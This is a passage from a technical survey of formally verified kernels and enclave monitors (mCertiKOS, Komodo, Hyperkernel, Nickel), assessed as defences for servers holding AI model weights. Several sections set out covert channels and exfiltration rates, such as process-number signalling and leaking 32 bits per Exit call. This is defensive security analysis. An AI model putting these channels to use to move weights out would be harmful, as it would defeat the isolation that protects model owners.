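Where the seL4 team derived from capabilities what each domain may learn, Costanzo and colleagues let the person doing the proof write it down directly, as an observation function. The function takes a domain $l$ and a state $\sigma$ and returns everything that $l$ may observe in that state, written $O_l(\sigma)$. Two states are indistinguishable to $l$ when the function returns the same result for both. The unwinding condition is then that, whenever $\sigma_1$ can lead to $\sigma_1'$ and $\sigma_2$ to $\sigma_2'$,

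$O_l(\sigma_1) = O_l(\sigma_2)$ must imply $O_l(\sigma_1') = O_l(\sigma_2')$.

The function expresses isolation when it returns only the domain's own data. Suppose a program sets $a$ to $x + y$ and adds 2 to $b$. If Alice's function returns $a$, $x$ and $y$, and Bob's returns $b$, the program satisfies the condition, which means that Alice can learn nothing about $b$ and Bob can learn nothing about $a$, $x$ or $y$.

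The function can also return something computed from secrets, which allows partial release. In the paper's example, a company wants to publish the average of its employees' salaries but no individual salary. With two salaries $x$ and $y$, the function for Alice, a member of the public, is

$O_{Alice}(\sigma) = (\sigma(x) + \sigma(y)) / 2$.

Salaries of 40,000 and 60,000 are then indistinguishable to Alice from salaries of 30,000 and 70,000, since both pairs average 50,000. A program may show her the average but not $x$, because $x$ is 40,000 in one run and 30,000 in the other.

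The condition fails if the company raises the first salary by 10% and leaves the second alone, because the averages become 52,000 and 51,500 and the two states are no longer indistinguishable. It should fail, since anyone who knows about the raise and sees the average before and after it can work out the first salary. An observation function for a model's answers would have the same problem, because a weight server releases something new with every query.

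Costanzo and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this freedom. People have to read the function and judge whether it expresses what they meant, and a complicated one can permit more disclosure than its author realised. If the function returned the entire state, every deterministic program would count as secure.

The function for mCertiKOS lets a process observe its own output, its saved registers, its remaining memory quota, how many child processes it has and whether it is currently running. The process can observe the processor's registers only while it is running. It can also observe its own memory, but only through virtual addresses, the addresses that programs use. The kernel's page tables translate these into physical addresses, the data's actual locations in the machine's memory, but the function never returns a physical address.

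### From whole calls to single instructions

Costanzo and colleagues proved the unwinding condition for a specification in which each system call happens in one step. The code takes many steps to do the same thing, and some of those steps break the condition. For example, Alice and Bob's program could have been written with an extra first line:

- a = b
- a = x + y
- b = b + 2

The first line copies Bob's secret into $a$, which Alice can observe, and the second line overwrites $a$. Nobody reads $a$ in between, so the program as a whole is harmless, but a line-by-line check would reject it.

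The kernel's page fault handler does this. It runs when a process uses a virtual address that has no memory behind it yet. The handler takes the first free page from a shared pool, so the page's physical address can leak information, as in the earlier allocator example. It must hold that address in a register while it updates the page table, but it overwrites the register before it finishes.

The team therefore defined security for the assembly code in terms of whole runs. Each process has an output buffer that the code can add to but not remove from. The code is secure for a process if any two runs that start from indistinguishable states produce the same output for that process, and either both finish or both don't.

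Simulation connects the two definitions. mCertiKOS has 32 layers. The code of each layer calls operations of the layer below, and the bottom layer is a model of the x86 hardware. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the team proved that every step of the upper layer corresponds to some sequence of steps in the lower one. An extension of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, translates the parts written in C to assembly.

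A simulation does not automatically preserve security. Costanzo and colleagues avoid the refinement paradox as the seL4 team did, by allowing no choices that a domain can see. But their observation functions bring a second problem, which they illustrate with a call that swaps $x$ and $y$. The specification says that $z$ doesn't change. The code uses $z$ as temporary storage:

- z = x
- x = y
- y = z

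If $x$ starts at 42, $z$ ends at 42. Suppose $x$ is secret, $z$ is observable, and the simulation requires only $x$ and $y$ to match between the layers. The simulation proof succeeds and the specification is secure, yet the code leaks $x$. To prevent this, every simulation must meet an extra condition. If two upper states are indistinguishable to $l$, any lower states that correspond to them must also be indistinguishable to $l$. The team found this condition easy to prove in practice, and says it usually fails only when someone has chosen a bad observation function. In this example, nobody outside the call should be able to observe $z$.

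The final theorem is that the assembly code is secure over whole runs if the top layer satisfies the unwinding condition, the simulation satisfies the extra condition, and the hardware model is deterministic.

One difficulty remained in the top layer. While another process is running, the observer can't see the registers, so the next instruction may differ between two states that look the same to the observer. For example, the other process might yield the processor back to the observer in one state and keep running in the other. The team solved this by defining a separate version of the machine for each observer, which leaves out other processes' turns so that a yield seems to return at once. They then proved that leaving the processor reveals nothing, that other processes' steps don't change anything the observer can see, and that returning restores the same registers in both runs. The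 proof for yielding took 960 of the 1,621 lines of proof about individual operations.

### The process-number leak

The original mCertiKOS gave each new child process the lowest unused number and returned that number to the parent. Suppose Alice creates a child, stores its number as $x$, and yields. When she gets the processor back, she creates another child and stores its number as $y$. Then $y - x - 1$ is the number of processes that others created in the meantime. If $x$ is 5 and $y$ is 9, others created processes 6, 7 and 8.

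Two cooperating processes could use this to communicate. For instance, the sender could create one process for a 1 and none for a 0. None of the kernel's nine operations ends a process, so the numbers would run out long before the sender finished sending a file of weights. But sending a 256-bit encryption key would use only about 400.

The repair sets a limit $mc$ on how many children a process may have. If process $i$ already has $c$ children, its next child gets the number

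$i \cdot mc + c + 1$.

With $mc = 3$, process 1 can only create processes 4, 5 and 6, and process 2 can only create 7, 8 and 9. In general, the children of process $i$ are numbered $3i + 1$ to $3i + 3$, and those of process $i + 1$ start at $3i + 4$, so no two parents' ranges overlap. A child's number now depends only on its parent's number and how many children the parent has, both of which the parent can already observe.

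This scheme wastes process numbers, just as fixed quotas waste memory. A process with no children still reserves three numbers, and the numbers roughly triple with each generation. Process 1's first child is 4, 4's first child is 13, and 13's first child is 40.

### Registers, pages and quotas

The proof exposed another leak in the assembly code for switching between processes. When a page fault occurs, an x86 processor stores the virtual address that caused it in a register called CR2. The kernel didn't save or clear CR2 when it switched processes, so the next process could call the page fault handler without causing a fault, and the handler would act on an address that belonged to the previous process. The team fixed this with one line of assembly that sets CR2 to zero.

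The team solved two other problems by proving new facts about the kernel, without changing its code. The first would arise if two virtual addresses shared a physical page. Suppose addresses $v$ and $v'$ lead to the same physical page in one run, but to different pages with identical contents in a second run. The process sees the same values in both runs, but if it writes to $v$, the value at $v'$ changes only in the first run. The team ruled this out by proving that the kernel never maps a physical page twice. Processes therefore can't share memory, which would be one of the faster ways to pass data between the parts of a weight server.

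The other problem was running out of memory. All processes draw on one pool, so a request for a page might succeed in one run and fail in another because other processes had emptied the pool. But each process has a quota, and the team proved that the unused quotas never add up to more than the number of free pages. If the pool is empty in one run, every unused quota in that run is therefore zero. A process can observe its own unused quota, so that quota is zero in both runs, and the kernel refuses the request in both, even if one has free pages.

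The quotas control only how many pages a process gets, and other processes still affect which pages it gets. This doesn't affect Costanzo and colleagues' theorem because their model has no cache. On real hardware, a process could learn something about a page's physical address from cache timing.

### Communication and preemption

The whole security proof is 6,285 lines of Coq, including 2,192 for the general framework and 1,619 for new facts about the kernel such as the quota rule. The information-flow proof for seL4 has more than four times as many lines. Reid's notes on the paper, *End-to-end verification of information flow security for C and assembly programs*, give two reasons why the mCertiKOS proof is so short. The team built on more than 200,000 lines of existing refinement proofs and left out communication between processes. Reid thinks that omission removes much of what makes an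 operating system useful, "leaving you with little more than time-sharing".

The team disabled all explicit communication between processes for the proof. By the time of the paper, it had begun to restore some in a version where processes numbered up to some limit $k$ may send each other messages. In that version, the theorem applies only to observers numbered above $k$. On a weight server, the inference program must send answers to the release component, which must pass them to the network software. All three would need numbers no higher than $k$, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about what the network software learns.

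mCertiKOS was also non-preemptive, meaning that a process keeps the processor until it yields. A faulty or malicious process could therefore stop the whole server by never yielding.

### Three gaps between model and processor

Costanzo and colleagues prove their theorem for a model of x86 assembly based on CompCert's. They make no claim about real x86 chips, and they describe three gaps between the model and the hardware.

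They call the first the completeness gap, because the model leaves out many instructions. Their example is RDTSC, which reads a counter that increases with every clock cycle. A process that reads it before and after yielding can tell how long other processes ran. In the model, a program containing RDTSC isn't a valid program, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A processor setting could close this gap by handing control to the kernel whenever an ordinary program tries to use RDTSC. The kernel could then stop the program, or return a count that includes only the program's own running time.

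The soundness gap is the possibility that an instruction behaves differently on the chip than in the proof's hardware model. Every proof about software has a similar gap.

The safety gap is more serious for a weight server. If a program does something for which the machine model defines no behaviour, the theorem no longer applies, though a real processor would keep running. Applying the proof to a real machine therefore requires assuming that no user program ever does this. Costanzo and colleagues call this "quite a heavyweight assumption", since user programs are supposed to be arbitrary. A thief who has planted code on the server can deliberately choose instructions that the model doesn't cover.

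They planned to replace this part of the model with a much simpler one. Each instruction of a user program would either enter the kernel, access memory through the page tables, or read and write only the registers in the model. The remaining assumption would be that instructions of the third kind use only those registers. RDTSC doesn't, so the model would have to treat it separately.

### The disagreement about seL4

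Costanzo and colleagues criticise the seL4 proof for assuming that the assembly code is correct. The CR2 leak supports this criticism, since it was in the context switch, the kind of code that a proof about C alone doesn't cover. They also object that seL4's machine model is too abstract to include address translation, page faults and context switches, which are therefore unverified. They concede that the security property they proved doesn't improve on seL4's, which allows communication along permitted routes.

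The seL4 Foundation accepts the point about assembly, but says that people have reviewed this code thoroughly by hand and that at least two other research groups have shown such code can be verified. It sees combining these proofs in one framework as the remaining challenge. It disagrees about virtual memory, saying that the mechanism that protects programs from one another is fully verified and that the weak point concerns only the kernel's own memory accesses.

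mCertiKOS has no counterpart to seL4's check of the compiled binary, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues list among that project's results. The mCertiKOS proof stops at assembly, and GCC then turns the assembly into machine code. So the Yale team proves the handwritten assembly but trusts the last translation, while the seL4 project does the reverse.

Neither proof covers the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), the processor's small store of recently used address translations. If a kernel changes a page table but doesn't clear the old entry from the TLB, a program may still reach a page that now belongs to another program. The seL4 proof assumes that the kernel manages the TLB correctly, and the mCertiKOS model doesn't include a TLB.

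For a weight server, the ban on communication is a more serious limitation than seL4's few hundred lines of unproved assembly. Specialists can review a few hundred lines closely, though the CR2 leak shows how easy it is to miss one register.

### Later work on CertiKOS

In *Virtual Timeline* (2020), Liu, Rieg and colleagues added preemption, which lets a timer interrupt take the processor away from a program at any moment, and extended the noninterference proof to cover it. The kernel still runs on one core, and its processes still can't communicate.

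The old proof compared two runs step by step, which worked because the kernel switched programs only when one yielded. A timer may interrupt one run at a point where it doesn't interrupt the other. The team had to prove that a program can't detect whether it has been interrupted, so the kernel must restore the program's registers exactly.

This proof exposed a flaw in the context switch specification, which left the contents of the floating-point registers and a control register undefined. The 2016 theorem was still true, because noninterference only compares one run with another, and a switch that corrupts the registers identically in both runs leaks nothing. So a kernel can satisfy a confidentiality theorem and still corrupt a program's data. Liu and colleagues also describe the assembly coverage slightly more cautiously than the 2016 paper, as "most of the assembly routines".

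Liu and colleagues' scheduler gives each task a budget and a period, such as 2 time slots in every 5. A high-priority task may use its whole budget or finish early, so when other tasks run depends on what it does. seL4's fixed schedule prevents this variation. Liu and colleagues allow it and prove that no task can detect it, provided tasks have no access to global time.

That condition also rules out devices that reveal the time. A network card can timestamp messages, and even without timestamps, a program can estimate the time by counting packets if their usual arrival rate is known. The network software on a weight server receives packets constantly, so it would break the condition. Liu and colleagues add a system call that can safely replace a clock for some uses. It returns the amount of time or number of instructions the calling process has used, from a counter that stops whenever that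 process isn't running.

Preemption made the work much larger, with about 76,800 lines of changes, nearly 16,900 of them for noninterference. *Compositional Virtual Timelines* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) then added about 36,600 lines for a scheduler that always runs the group of tasks with the earliest deadline. The paper proves that the order in which a group's own tasks run doesn't depend on other groups. The proof covers only scheduling and, like the 2020 proof, leaves out interference through caches.

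A separate version of the kernel, mC2, runs on several cores and lets them work on the kernel's data at the same time. Its reported result is functional correctness, and neither of the two later papers mentions a confidentiality proof for it. Such a proof could not simply reuse the argument that no program sees the middle of a system call, because a program on another core may be running during the call.

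## The Komodo enclave monitor

A server that runs seL4 or mCertiKOS has to trust that kernel with everything on the machine. An enclave monitor leaves the existing operating system in charge but treats it as an attacker. An enclave is a small protected program whose memory and registers the operating system can't read or change, although the operating system still decides when the enclave runs and how much memory it gets. Intel built enclaves into its processors under the name SGX. In *Komodo*, Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues (2017) argued that software should do most of what SGX does in hardware. They built such a monitor and proved that it protects enclaves' secrets.

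### What the hardware still has to do

SGX encrypts a region of memory, adds instructions for building and running enclaves, and checks address translations against a table of the encrypted pages. Some of the instructions are complicated. For example, the one that adds a page to an enclave must check that the page is free and the enclave is in the right state, then update two data structures, while preventing other cores from interfering. Intel verified abstract models of SGX, but Ferraiuolo and colleagues found no formal connection between those models and the chips, and Intel had already patched at least one vulnerability.

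Hardware is also slow to change. In October 2014, Intel specified a second version of SGX that lets enclaves gain and lose memory while running. Three years later, Intel still hadn't announced a processor with that feature.

Komodo leaves four jobs to the hardware:

- It isolates a region of memory from the operating system and from devices.
- It provides a protected processor mode for the monitor, and an ordinary user mode for enclaves.
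- It provides a starting point for attestation.
- It supplies random numbers for cryptographic keys.

The Komodo prototype uses TrustZone, a feature of many Arm processors that divides execution into two "worlds". Linux and its applications run in the normal world. The monitor and the enclaves run in the secure world, and Linux can invoke the monitor only through a special instruction, the secure monitor call.

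### Attestation

A company that wants to run its model on a machine it doesn't control needs to know which software will receive the weights, and attestation provides evidence of this. A trusted part of the machine computes a hash of the program, a short number that in practice changes if any byte of the program changes. It then authenticates the hash with a key that no other software can use. The company sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the hash matches the one it expects. Attestation also makes a proof useful to outsiders, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a machine was running the verified monitor.

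In Komodo's design, the hardware or an early boot program attests to a hash of the monitor, and the monitor attests to the enclaves. The team built only the second step, and only for use within one machine. When the machine starts, the monitor generates a secret key. An enclave that calls `Attest` receives a message authentication code, a checksum that only the holder of the key can compute. The code covers the enclave's hash and 256 bits that the enclave chooses. The enclave can use those bits to authenticate a public key and so set up encrypted communication.

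Another enclave on the same machine can check the code by calling `Verify`, but a company elsewhere cannot. Komodo's design includes a trusted enclave that would attest to the other enclaves for outsiders, but the team had not yet written it.

*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) describes a chain that does start in hardware, but for a different monitor, adapted from a small hypervisor called Tyche. A processor feature such as Intel TXT starts the monitor. A TPM, a component that stores and signs hashes, records the monitor's identity in two of its registers. The monitor then loads a hash of the application's transcript into a third register and has the TPM sign the registers.

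### The life of an enclave

The monitor keeps a database that records the type and owning enclave of each page in its isolated memory. The operating system specifies which pages to use, and the call fails if they aren't free. Because the monitor never chooses a page itself, it avoids the problem that "some free page" caused in the earlier allocator, where the choice could depend on a secret.

Suppose the operating system is building an enclave from pages 20 to 24. It first calls `InitAddrspace` with pages 20 and 21. Page 20 becomes the address-space page, which identifies the enclave, and page 21 becomes its top-level page table. The monitor must check that both pages are free and that they are different. The team's earlier, unverified monitor, about 950 lines of C and assembly, omitted the second check, so one page could have ended up in both roles. They noticed the omission only when they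 tried to prove that the call keeps the database consistent.

`InitL2PTable` turns page 22 into a second-level page table. `MapSecure` then makes page 23 a data page at a virtual address that the operating system chooses, and copies a page of ordinary memory into it. For `MapSecure`, the monitor must check that page 23 is free, that a page table exists for the chosen address, and that the source is ordinary memory.

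The unverified monitor got the last check wrong. It rejected addresses in the enclaves' memory but accepted those of its own code and data. A malicious operating system could therefore have made the monitor copy its own memory into an enclave that the operating system controlled. `MapInsecure` needs the same check. It maps a page of ordinary memory into the enclave so that the enclave can exchange data with the outside.

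`InitThread` makes page 24 a thread and sets the address where it starts. The operating system then calls `Finalise`, after which the monitor blocks it from mapping more pages or adding threads. The call also fixes the enclave's measurement, the hash that the monitor uses for attestation. The hash covers the address, permissions and initial contents of every data page, and the starting address of every thread. If the operating system builds the wrong enclave, the measurement will differ from the expected value.

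`Enter` runs an idle thread of a finalised enclave. The monitor loads the enclave's page table, makes sure the processor holds no outdated address translations, and clears the registers that don't carry arguments. If an interrupt arrives, the monitor saves the enclave's registers in the thread page and marks the thread as suspended. The operating system can then continue the thread with `Resume` but can't restart it. An enclave calls `Exit` with a return value when it finishes its work.

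To dismantle the enclave, the operating system calls `Stop`, which prevents the enclave from ever running again, and then calls `Remove` for each page. The monitor must refuse to remove a data page while the enclave can still run. It also counts references to the address-space page, which must be removed last.

The later version added dynamic memory. The operating system can give a running enclave spare pages with `AllocSpare`, and the enclave decides whether to use each one for data or as a page table. The operating system can take back any page that is still spare.

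### From a model of Armv7 to assembly code

Ferraiuolo and colleagues wrote the specifications in Dafny, a language whose verifier uses Z3 to check proofs. The first specification is a model of the 32-bit Armv7 processor. It covers registers, memory, privilege modes, interrupts and the 25 instructions the monitor needs. Verified code can't use an instruction outside the model, because Dafny would have no rule for what the instruction does.

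Enclaves may run any code, so the model allows an enclave to leave any values in its own registers and in the pages that its page tables let it write. This removes the assumption that weakened the mCertiKOS theorem, that no user program ever executes an instruction the model lacks. The proof still assumes that enclave code affects nothing beyond those registers and pages. The model has no floating-point or vector registers, so the proof does not cover data that an enclave might leave in them.

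The model also tracks the TLB, which the seL4 and mCertiKOS proofs leave out. Any write to a page table marks the TLB as inconsistent, and clearing the TLB marks it as consistent again. The monitor may start an enclave only when the TLB is consistent, so the team had to prove that the monitor clears it whenever necessary.

The second specification describes the monitor's behaviour. It treats most calls as mathematical functions that take the page database and the call's arguments and return an error code and a new database. It also requires every call from the operating system to preserve the non-volatile registers and set the others to zero unless they hold results. This prevents data from the monitor or an enclave from leaking through the registers.

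The monitor is written in Vale, an assembly language that lets programmers attach conditions to short sequences of instructions. The Vale tool turns the code and its conditions into a proof that Dafny checks, so a bug in Vale can't make a false proof succeed. A short program then prints the verified instructions as ordinary assembly text. Komodo therefore depends on that program, the assembler and the linker, but not on a C compiler.

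Proving assembly directly led to some odd code. The monitor runs an enclave repeatedly until it exits, and after each run must test whether to stop. At that point, every register the enclave can see holds the enclave's data, so the monitor has no register free for the test. The team therefore stored the answer in the lowest bit of the monitor's stack pointer. They accepted ugly code, which they could prove correct, to avoid a more complicated processor model that everyone would have to trust.

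### Confidentiality and integrity

The attacker in Komodo's theorems controls the operating system and one malicious enclave, which work together. Let $s$ be the state of the machine and $d$ the page database. The proof defines when two states are indistinguishable to an observer $L$, written $(s_1, d_1) \approx_L (s_2, d_2)$. Both theorems then have the same form. If

$(s_1, d_1) \approx_L (s_2, d_2)$

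and a call from the operating system takes the first state to $(s_1', d_1')$ and the second to $(s_2', d_2')$, then

$(s_1', d_1') \approx_L (s_2', d_2')$.

A single call here can be long. A call to `Enter` includes everything the enclave does until control returns to the operating system.

For the integrity theorem, the observer is a trusted enclave. Two states are indistinguishable to it under these conditions:

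- The same pages are free in both, and the same pages belong to the enclave.
- The enclave's own pages have the same contents in both.
- Every other page has the same type in both. Page tables and address-space pages also have the same contents, and threads are suspended in both or in neither.

For the confidentiality theorem, the observer is the attacker. The same conditions apply, with the malicious enclave in place of the trusted one, and ordinary memory and all registers that the operating system can read must also be the same in both states. Another enclave's data pages and saved registers may differ, which are the secrets the theorem protects. If an enclave held weights in its data pages, the attacker would see the same thing after each call whatever the weights were, apart from the permitted releases.

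The definition generously assumes that the attacker can see the type of every page and the contents of every page table. Ferraiuolo and colleagues say that the operating system can't tell whether an enclave has used a spare page for data or as a page table. That follows from the design of the calls, and the confidentiality theorem alone would not establish it.

The integrity theorem is meant to show that the attacker can't influence a trusted enclave's state. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues point out a gap in it. A call that let the operating system overwrite an enclave's memory with zeros would satisfy the theorem, because both of the runs it compares would end with the same zeros. Komodo has no such call, and the specification of the monitor's behaviour rules it out. Nelson's group had already re-verified a version of Komodo with their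 tool, Serval, using a definition that excludes this case.

Nelson and colleagues also place Komodo's property closer to nonleakage, the kind that seL4 has, than to Goguen and Meseguer's original definition.

### What the operating system learns

The plain theorem is false for any useful enclave, because an enclave has to return results. The team proved a weaker version that permits the following releases to the operating system:

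- the type of exception or interrupt that ended the enclave's run
- the fact that the enclave called `Exit`, and the value it returned
- which spare pages the enclave has put to use, and which data pages it has freed

Four axioms in the proof permit these releases, each only at a particular point. For example, when an enclave calls the monitor, register R0 holds the call's number, and one axiom permits the release of that number. The axiom applies only just after such a call, because otherwise it would also permit the release of whatever the enclave had in R0 when an interrupt arrived.

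In effect, each axiom lets the proof treat the released value as equal in the two runs. Nelson and colleagues point out that people must audit the axioms, and that the condition on single calls no longer implies a noninterference theorem for whole sequences of calls. seL4's theorem does cover whole sequences, because its policy includes the permitted routes from the start.

An enclave can also leak secrets through ordinary memory, since it may write to any ordinary page in its address space and the operating system can read what it writes. The proof assumes that these writes do not depend on the enclave's private state, so it covers leaks by the monitor but not by the enclave's own code. An AI model's answers depend on its weights, so an enclave that wrote the answers to ordinary memory, even encrypted, would break this assumption.

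### Why page-fault attacks fail

On SGX, the operating system manages the enclave's page tables and can use them to spy on it. The operating system marks a page as absent. When the enclave next uses that page, the processor reports a page fault to the operating system, revealing which page the enclave used. If an enclave runs code on one page when a bit of its key is 1 and on another page when the bit is 0, the operating system can work out the key from the sequence of faults without seeing the enclave's memory. Ferraiuolo and colleagues say the known defences have high overhead and require recompiling the enclave's code.

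Komodo keeps the page tables in isolated memory, and the monitor won't remove a data page from an enclave that can still run, so the operating system cannot cause a fault. If an enclave faults because of its own bug, the monitor ends the run and reports only the type of exception, not the address.

Komodo's team acknowledges that the attack fails only because Komodo can't move an enclave's pages to disk when memory runs short. Operating systems use page faults partly for this purpose. The team hoped to add the feature later by letting enclaves handle their own faults, so that the operating system would still not see them.

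### Size, effort and speed

The monitor contains 875 instructions in Vale, before the printer expands them into a file of 26,800 lines. The proof has 18,655 lines, of which 2,644 are for noninterference, about a tenth of seL4's figure. The trusted specifications, including the printer, come to 4,446 lines, more than the 2,710 lines of implementation. Checking everything takes about 4 core-hours.

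The whole project took about two person-years, not counting a hashing routine reused from earlier work. The first version took about 1.5 person-years, including the time to learn tools that were still changing. Adding dynamic memory took another 6 person-months, of which only 3 person-weeks went into updating the noninterference proofs. Ferraiuolo and colleagues take this as evidence that verified software can change faster than hardware.

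Much of the saving comes from how little Komodo does. It has no scheduler, device drivers or messaging between enclaves, so a server must get these from another program. The automated proofs were fragile. A small change could make Z3 time out on a seemingly unrelated proof, usually with no useful explanation. The team once spent a week changing how the code defines an aligned address, because reasoning about remainders after division by 4 was slowing the proofs down.

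On a Raspberry Pi 2, calling a Komodo enclave and returning took 738 cycles, compared with about 7,100 that other researchers had measured for SGX. Ferraiuolo and colleagues call this an order of magnitude better. But the Intel processor had a faster clock, so Komodo was about four times as fast in actual time. SGX was also encrypting memory. The team tested one realistic enclave, a notary program that signs and orders documents, and it ran as fast as the same program running as an ordinary Linux process.

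### What the proof takes for granted

The theorems assume that the processor, Dafny, Z3, the assembler, the linker and the bootloader all work correctly. The bootloader, which sets up the monitor's memory, was unverified C and assembly in the prototype, although the team believed it would be easier to verify than the monitor.

When the team ran the verified monitor, they found bugs only in trusted code or in parts of the system that the specifications didn't fully describe. The printer used the wrong version of a status register in some instructions. The code lacked barrier instructions, which Arm processors need after certain changes to their settings. The bootloader, the monitor and the Linux driver also configured the caches inconsistently, so the two worlds could read different contents from the same page. seL4's defect record shows a similar pattern.

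Linux may use several cores, but the monitor and all the enclaves must share one. The simplest way to support more cores would be a single lock that lets only one core run the monitor at a time, which would preserve most of the reasoning in the existing proof.

The proof does not cover side channels such as cache timing. The reused hashing routine is an exception, because its earlier proof covers cache and timing leaks. An attacker who controls the operating system is well placed to use these channels, because they can choose when the enclave runs and run their own code on other cores at the same time.

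Defending against physical attacks requires separate hardware. If an attacker might read the memory chips or the wires to them, the machine must encrypt memory or keep enclaves in the processor's on-chip memory, which is small. SGX's encryption also detects tampering, but this detection slows the machine and limits the size of the protected region. Komodo could not use SGX's encryption because only SGX has access to it. AMD had proposed encryption that scales to large memories but does not detect tampering.

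The Raspberry Pi 2 has neither kind of protection, and it can't isolate the secure world's memory from Linux. Ferraiuolo and colleagues say that the prototype "offers no practical security". They argue that moving it to a suitable Arm platform would not change the proof, since the missing features affect only how the machine starts. Nobody is likely to move this code, because Microsoft's *Project Komodo* repository is marked as unmaintained and has been read-only since November 2023.

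### A weight server with an untrusted host

Komodo's threat model would suit a company whose weights are on a machine that other people administer. If the inference program ran in an enclave, an intruder who took over Linux, or an operator with full administrative rights, couldn't read the weights from the enclave's memory. They could stop the server, since the operating system decides when enclaves run, but that wouldn't reveal the weights.

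The prototype is far too small for a frontier model. An enclave has at most 1 GB of address space, about a thousandth of what one terabyte of weights would need.

A larger version would still not protect weights on an ordinary GPU. Komodo requires hardware that keeps untrusted devices out of the isolated memory, which is a stronger safeguard than seL4's assumption that such devices behave correctly. But the GPU is itself a device, and in Komodo the untrusted operating system runs the device drivers. If the enclave copied weights to the GPU, they would leave the memory that the proof protects, so the GPU would need its own enclave protection.

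Komodo also has no equivalent of the release component, which on seL4 could be the inference program's only route to the network. Every Komodo enclave can return values directly to the operating system. Code that a thief planted in the inference program could send out 32 bits of the weights with each call to `Exit`. At the prototype's speed of about 1.2 million calls a second, it could send out a terabyte in less than two and a half days without violating either theorem.

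## Hyperkernel, Nickel and Serval

Most of the effort behind seL4, mCertiKOS and Komodo went into proofs that people wrote or guided by hand. A group at the University of Washington tried to remove that work with a method it calls push-button verification. The developer writes a specification and ordinary code, and an SMT solver either proves that the two agree or returns a counterexample, which is a state and arguments for which they disagree. After applying the method to file systems, the group used it to prove a kernel called Hyperkernel correct. It then built Nickel, which checks noninterference, and Serval, which checks machine code.

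### What Hyperkernel gave up

*Hyperkernel* (Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues, 2017) starts from xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. It specifies in Python what each of 50 system calls and other kernel entry points should do. A verifier runs the compiled C code on symbols instead of numbers and follows every branch, which produces one formula for everything the code can do.

Let $f_{spec}(s, x)$ be the state that the specification requires after a call with arguments $x$, and $f_{impl}(t, x)$ the state that the code produces. Write $match(s, t)$ when the kernel's data in state $t$ is well formed and agrees with the specification's state $s$. The claim to prove is

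$match(s, t) \Rightarrow match(f_{spec}(s, x), f_{impl}(t, x))$ for all $s$, $t$ and $x$.

The verifier uses Z3 to search for values that make this false. If Z3 proves that none exist, the code is correct. If Z3 finds some, the developer can use them as a test case. For example, if a programmer forgets to check an argument, Z3 returns a value that makes the kernel read past the end of a table.

Z3 can do this only if the formulas stay small, so Hyperkernel avoids loops whose length depends on the size of the system. This required changing system calls such as `dup`, which gives a program a second number for a file it has open. In Unix, `dup` must return the lowest number not in use, so the kernel has to search a table. In Hyperkernel, the program proposes a number and the kernel only checks that it is free. Programs also choose their own memory pages and release them one per call. With these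 changes, raising the maximum number of pages a hundredfold didn't noticeably lengthen verification.

The second concession was to make the kernel's virtual addresses equal the physical ones. In a typical kernel, two virtual addresses can lead to the same physical location, and a proof has to keep track of this, which is why the team abandoned an earlier version. The final kernel runs each process much like a virtual machine, with separate page tables. In this design, a minimal system call takes 490 cycles, compared with 125 on Linux, and the trusted startup code is larger and more complicated.

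Finally, the proof covers LLVM IR, not the C source or the machine code. LLVM IR is an intermediate language that the compiler produces between the two, and its rules are simpler than C's. The translation from LLVM IR to machine code is still trusted, as are the startup code and the assembly that saves and restores registers. The team checked some of this with separate tools. The CR2 leak in mCertiKOS was in this kind of save-and-restore assembly.

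The project took several researchers about a year, most of it spent trying out designs. After that, one of them could verify a new system call within an hour. Checking the whole kernel took about 15 minutes on eight cores.

Hyperkernel also handles DMA better than seL4's proof does. The kernel uses hardware protection to confine devices to a reserved region of memory, and the proof assumes that anything read from that region could have any value. The proof therefore doesn't depend on correct device behavior, though it does depend on the IOMMU working. The verifier exposed a mistake in both the specification and the code, which allowed the kernel to reclaim the pages of an IOMMU table while a device was still using that table. Comparing the code with the specification could not have revealed the mistake, because both contained it, but the team caught it with a separate list of general properties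 that every call has to preserve.

Hyperkernel proves memory isolation, for example that a process can write only to pages it owns. This is weaker than noninterference. Every process can read the kernel's list of free pages, so Hyperkernel has the same leak as the shared pool in the earlier allocator example.

### Nickel's policy and definition

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues built Nickel to detect leaks like this. Nickel models a system as a state machine in which an action $a$ in state $s$ returns $output(s, a)$ and leads to exactly one next state, $step(s, a)$. Actions include system calls, context switches and a program's own memory accesses.

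A policy has three parts, $\langle D, \leadsto, dom \rangle$. $D$ is the set of domains, and $v \leadsto u$ means that $v$ may influence $u$ directly. The function $dom(a, s)$ gives the domain responsible for action $a$ in state $s$. The domain depends on the state because, as in seL4, the same system call may come from any program.

The definition of noninterference, like seL4's, starts from the set of domains that had a permitted route to the observer $u$ during a sequence of actions. This set is simpler to compute here than in seL4 because each action leads to only one next state.

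Next, $purge(\alpha, u, s)$ is the set of sequences that result from deleting some, all or none of the actions in $\alpha$ that had no permitted route to $u$. Let $init$ be the initial state and $u$ the domain that performs a further action $a$ after $\alpha$. The system satisfies noninterference if

$output(run(\alpha, init), a) = output(run(\alpha', init), a)$

for every $\alpha$, every $a$ and every $\alpha'$ in $purge(\alpha, u, init)$. In other words, deleting actions that had no permitted route to a domain never changes what that domain sees. Unlike seL4's nonleakage, this also hides whether those actions happened at all. It covers weights that a program writes into memory, since the writes are themselves actions that the test can delete.

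Z3 can't check every sequence, so Nickel uses unwinding conditions. The developer supplies an invariant $I$, a statement that should be true in every reachable state, and a relation $\sim_u$ for states that are indistinguishable to $u$. Z3 then checks these conditions for all actions $a$, all domains $u$ and all states $s$ and $t$ that satisfy $I$:

- $I$ is true in the initial state, and every action preserves it.
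- $\sim_u$ is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive.
- If $s \sim_{dom(a,s)} t$, then $dom(a, s) = dom(a, t)$.
- If $s \sim_u t$, then $dom(a, s) \leadsto u$ exactly when $dom(a, t) \leadsto u$.
- Output consistency: if $s \sim_{dom(a,s)} t$, then $output(s, a) = output(t, a)$.
- Local respect: if the policy forbids $dom(a, s) \leadsto u$, then $s \sim_u step(s, a)$.
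- Weak step consistency: if $s \sim_u t$ and $s \sim_{dom(a,s)} t$, then $step(s, a) \sim_u step(t, a)$.

The last three are based on Rushby's three conditions. The third and fourth are there because $dom$ depends on the state. Weak step consistency applies only to states that also look the same to the acting domain, which lets that domain pass its own data to $u$ where the policy allows it.

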